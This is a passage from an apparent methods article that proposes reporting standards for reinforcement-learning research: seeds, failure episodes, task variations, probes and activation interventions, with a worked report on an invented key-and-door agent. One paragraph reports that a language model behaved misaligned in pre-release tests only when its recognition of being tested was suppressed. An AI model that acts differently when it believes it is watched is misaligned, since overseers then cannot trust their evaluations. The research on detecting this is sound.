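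Osband and colleagues left internal measurements out of the standard analysis so that researchers could compare agents of any design. The suite also does not replace task variations, because researchers train an agent at each level of difficulty. The results therefore show how well agents learn as tasks get harder, not how a trained agent behaves when its environment changes.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that designers keep updating for systems already in use. It records known failure modes, how far tests before release justify conclusions about behaviour in use, and which events should trigger a new report. One question is whether people can understand the system's decisions through "meaningful intermediate quantities". Designers could cite a probe result as part of their answer, but they could also just answer no.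 Because these reports describe a system rather than a paper, they could cover the warehouse robot whose makers publish no claims about safety.

The closest existing rule to a reporting duty that depends on a paper's claims is in the Reinforcement Learning Conference's instructions to reviewers. RLC (2025) gives the example of a paper on a new method meant to learn richer features, which shows that the method performs better but doesn't measure its representations. Under the instructions, reviewers should treat any claim about representation learning in such a paper as unsupported, which counts as a major error. One seed can be enough for some claims, and reviewers shouldn't demand more environments just because a method may not be general. A reviewer who wants a task variation should therefore be able to name the claim it would test.

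In the table below, "causal tests" means interventions on a network's activations.

| Instrument | Seeds | Task variations | Failures | Representations | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 checklist (Pineau and colleagues) | Number of evaluation runs, error bars | No | Excluded data only | No | No |
| 2026 checklist (NeurIPS) | Error bars and their source | No | Limitations, compute for failed experiments | No | No |
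| Patterson and colleagues | Detailed advice | Suggested | Keep failed runs, report weak results | One example | No |
| Osband and colleagues | Fixed procedure for each experiment | Scaled tasks, with training on each | Shows where learning breaks down | Left out | No |
| Gilbert and colleagues | No | Ranges of simulation settings | Known failure modes, unexpected behaviour | Intermediate quantities | No |
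| RLC | Number of runs, valid statistics | No | No | Required if claimed | Only through the general rule that evidence must support claims |

AI companies also publish system cards, which describe the tests a model went through before release. Internal evidence could change how people read these documents. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model trained partly with reinforcement learning, the model showed misaligned behaviour only after researchers edited its internal activations to suppress its apparent recognition of the tests. To interpret that change, a reader also needs the rate of misaligned behaviour after equally large edits in random directions.

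### A graded standard

The standard below combines these instruments with the agent experiments described earlier. No conference seems to have adopted anything like it as a whole. The costs are rough estimates for an agent the size of the standard Atari network.

| Applies to | Item | Question it answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper | Score with its uncertainty, and the score of every seed | How well does the algorithm do, and how much of that is chance? | Most of the compute, though papers already report a score |
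| Every paper | Failure episodes | What happens when the agent fails? | A few hours |
| Every paper | At least one task variation | Does the agent cope when a familiar cue changes? | No new training, but up to several days if the environment is hard to edit |
| Every paper | Checkpoints and logged activations | Can other people test what the authors didn't? | About 0.2 GB per agent and a day's work |
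| Claims about representations | Hypothesis stated beforehand | Did the authors predict the result or search for it? | An hour |
| Claims about representations | Probe with controls | Did training make the information easier to read? | Minutes per probe, days to prepare labels |
| Claims about representations | Number of seeds analysed | Is the finding about one network or the algorithm? | One more analysis per seed, plus training if there are too few seeds |
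| Claims about representations | Null results | What did the authors look for and not find? | A table in the appendix |
| Claims about mechanism | Intervention with its control | Does the agent use the information? | Little compute, days to weeks of work |

### The minimum for every paper

Authors should report when they measured the score and how uncertain it is. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers on Atari 100k used the highest score during training instead of the final score. That choice changed the results by more than the real difference between the algorithms. Publishing every seed's score lets readers calculate the interquartile mean, the ordinary mean or the worst case themselves.

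Authors should choose failure episodes by a fixed rule, such as the ten with the lowest return and ten more at random. If an agent never fails in n test episodes, its true failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 5%. With 1,000 episodes and no failures, the limit is about 0.3%. This limit applies only to the conditions tested.

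The task variation is the most debatable part of the minimum, because papers that only compare algorithms don't strictly need it. The argument for including it is that it requires no new training and keeps readers from assuming too much about the agents. HackAtari already supplies many variations for Atari. Authors should pick one before seeing the results, preferably one that separates two cues that always agree in training, and report what the agent did as well as its score.

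Storage is a minor obstacle to releasing internal data. At 4 bytes per number, 100,000 steps of activations from the Atari network's 512-unit layer take up 205 MB, far more than the network's weights. Saving the console's 128 bytes of memory at each step adds only 13 MB and gives other researchers the labels they need for probes.

Logged activations are enough for probing, but interventions require the checkpoint and the exact version of the environment. Voluntary release may be enough to make sharing these common. The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019, when the organisers expected code but didn't require it. Some of that rise might have happened anyway.

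### Claims about representations

A hypothesis should specify the property, the layer, the data and the result that would count against it. Atrey and colleagues offer a convenient template that links a concept to a representation and a behaviour. For long tasks, the table of questions from the ForageWorld study can help researchers choose what to look for. Researchers can still report patterns they found by searching, as long as they label them as exploratory.

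The minimum controls for a probe are probes trained on an untrained network's activations and on the raw input. Selectivity can help flag a probe that memorises. The held-out episodes should include some in which the property and its usual cues do not occur together.

The number of seeds limits how far a finding generalises. Suppose researchers discover a feature in one network and then find it in all four others they check. If only 47% of networks had the feature, they would still find it in all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). To show at the 5% level that at least 90% of networks have it, they would need to find it in 29 out of 29. Few research teams could train that many large agents, so most papers should present such findings as facts about the networks examined.

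Reporting null results lets readers see how many tests could have produced a positive result. Patterson and colleagues describe the simplest correction for multiple tests, which is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 independent tests, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025 cuts the chance of at least one false positive from 64% to about 4.9%. Null results may be easier to publish now, since the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines list "Negative Results" as a type of contribution.

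### Claims about mechanism

Authors who claim that an agent uses some information should predict how a particular edit to its activations will change its actions, make the edit, and report the result next to that of a control. In the Sokoban tests by Bush and colleagues, even random vectors sometimes redirected the agent, so reporting only the success rate of the intended edit would exaggerate its effect.

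The control should match the edit in size, and authors should report results at a range of edit strengths, along with any loss of unrelated abilities. The runs take little compute because they don't require retraining the agent. Most of the work is finding the right activations and designing situations in which the prediction could fail.

### A one-page report on a key-and-door agent

This example uses a version of the corridor agent that can't see whether it holds the key. It gets a signal only when it picks the key up, so it has to remember afterwards. During training, it holds the key exactly when it has already visited cell 0, so its memory could record either fact. All the figures in the report are invented.

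| Item | Report (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | Seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Key in cell 0, door to the right of cell 6, start in cell 2. Entering the key's cell picks it up. Reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key, −0.01 per step. Episodes end at the door or after 50 steps. |
| Agent | Sees its cell number and the pickup signal. 32 recurrent units, trained with PPO, 10 seeds. |
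| Score | Mean return 0.805, 95% bootstrap interval 0.615 to 0.900, from 1,000 episodes per seed after training. Best possible: 0.91. Seeds 1–9 each averaged 0.90. Seed 10 never fetched the key and averaged −0.05. |
| Failure episodes | Seeds 1–9 failed in 65 of 9,000 episodes. In all 20 failures drawn at random, the agent moved right from cell 2 at the start, which has a probability of 0.01, and later left without the key. |
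| Task variation | Key removed. Seeds 1–8 turned round in cell 0 and walked to the door in 97% of episodes. Seed 9 stayed near cell 0 until time ran out in 94%. |
| Released | All 10 checkpoints, the environment code, and activations from 1,000 episodes per seed (about 12 MB in total). |
| Hypothesis stated beforehand | The recurrent units record whether the agent holds the key, not whether it has visited cell 0. |
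| Probe and controls | Linear probe for holding the key, tested on new episodes in cells 1 and 2, where guessing scores 50%. Trained network 99%, untrained network 64%, current observation 50%. With the key removed, the probe still reported a key after the visit to cell 0 in 97% of observations for seeds 1–8 and 4% for seed 9. |
| Seeds analysed | Seeds 1–9. Seed 10 never holds the key, so the probe has nothing to compare. |
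| Null results | The hypothesis failed in 8 of 9 seeds. The authors tested no other property or layer. |
| Claim about mechanism | Seeds 1–8 use a memory of visiting cell 0 to choose their direction in cells 1 and 2. |
| Intervention and control | After the visit, the authors subtracted the difference between the average activations after and before it. The probability of moving left rose from 0.01 to 0.95 in cells 1 and 2, as predicted, but only to 0.22 in cells 3 to 6. With 20 random directions of the same length, it never exceeded 0.03. |
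| Not tested | Other starting cells, or a pickup signal outside cell 0. |

Seed 10's failure causes the wide interval. The interquartile mean would be 0.90, hiding that failure completely. Readers also can't distinguish seed 9 from seeds 1–8 by score, although seed 9's memory records something different.

### Predicting behaviour in a new room

Suppose a reader wants to use the checkpoint from seed 3 in a room where the key is in cell 4. The agent still starts in cell 2. The report supports this prediction:

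1. The agent has not yet visited cell 0, so it walks left, away from the key.
2. It finds no key in cell 0 but turns round anyway, as it did in 97% of episodes with the key removed.
3. It now has a memory of the visit, so it walks right and picks up the key as it passes through cell 4.
4. It reaches the door after nine steps, for a return of 0.91.

The reader should therefore expect seed 3 to succeed about 97% of the time but take an unnecessary detour. Walking straight to the right would take five steps and earn 0.95. Seed 9 correctly tracks the key in its memory but should usually fail in this room, because it will wait near cell 0 for a key that isn't there. The main doubt about seed 3 is that it has never received the pickup signal in cell 4, and the signal might disrupt its memory.

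In another room, the key is back in cell 0 but the agent starts in cell 5. The authors never tested this start, so the reader has to rely on the intervention. With its memory edited to the state before the visit, the agent moved left with a probability of only 0.22 in cells 3 to 6. If that holds at every step, the chance of reaching the door before getting back to cell 2 is:

P = (1 − r³) / (1 − r⁵), where r = 0.22/0.78

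This gives 98%, so the agent should almost always leave without the key. The failure episodes support this estimate. For an agent in cell 3, the same calculation gives 72%. The agent has a 1% chance of moving there at the start, which implies a failure rate of about 0.7%, or 65 in 9,000 episodes.

An edited memory may differ from one that arises naturally, so the 98% figure is less certain than the direction of the prediction. The reader can check the prediction within minutes by loading the released checkpoint and starting the agent in cell 5. If the agent regularly goes back for the key, the report's account of how it chooses a direction in cells 3 to 6 is wrong.
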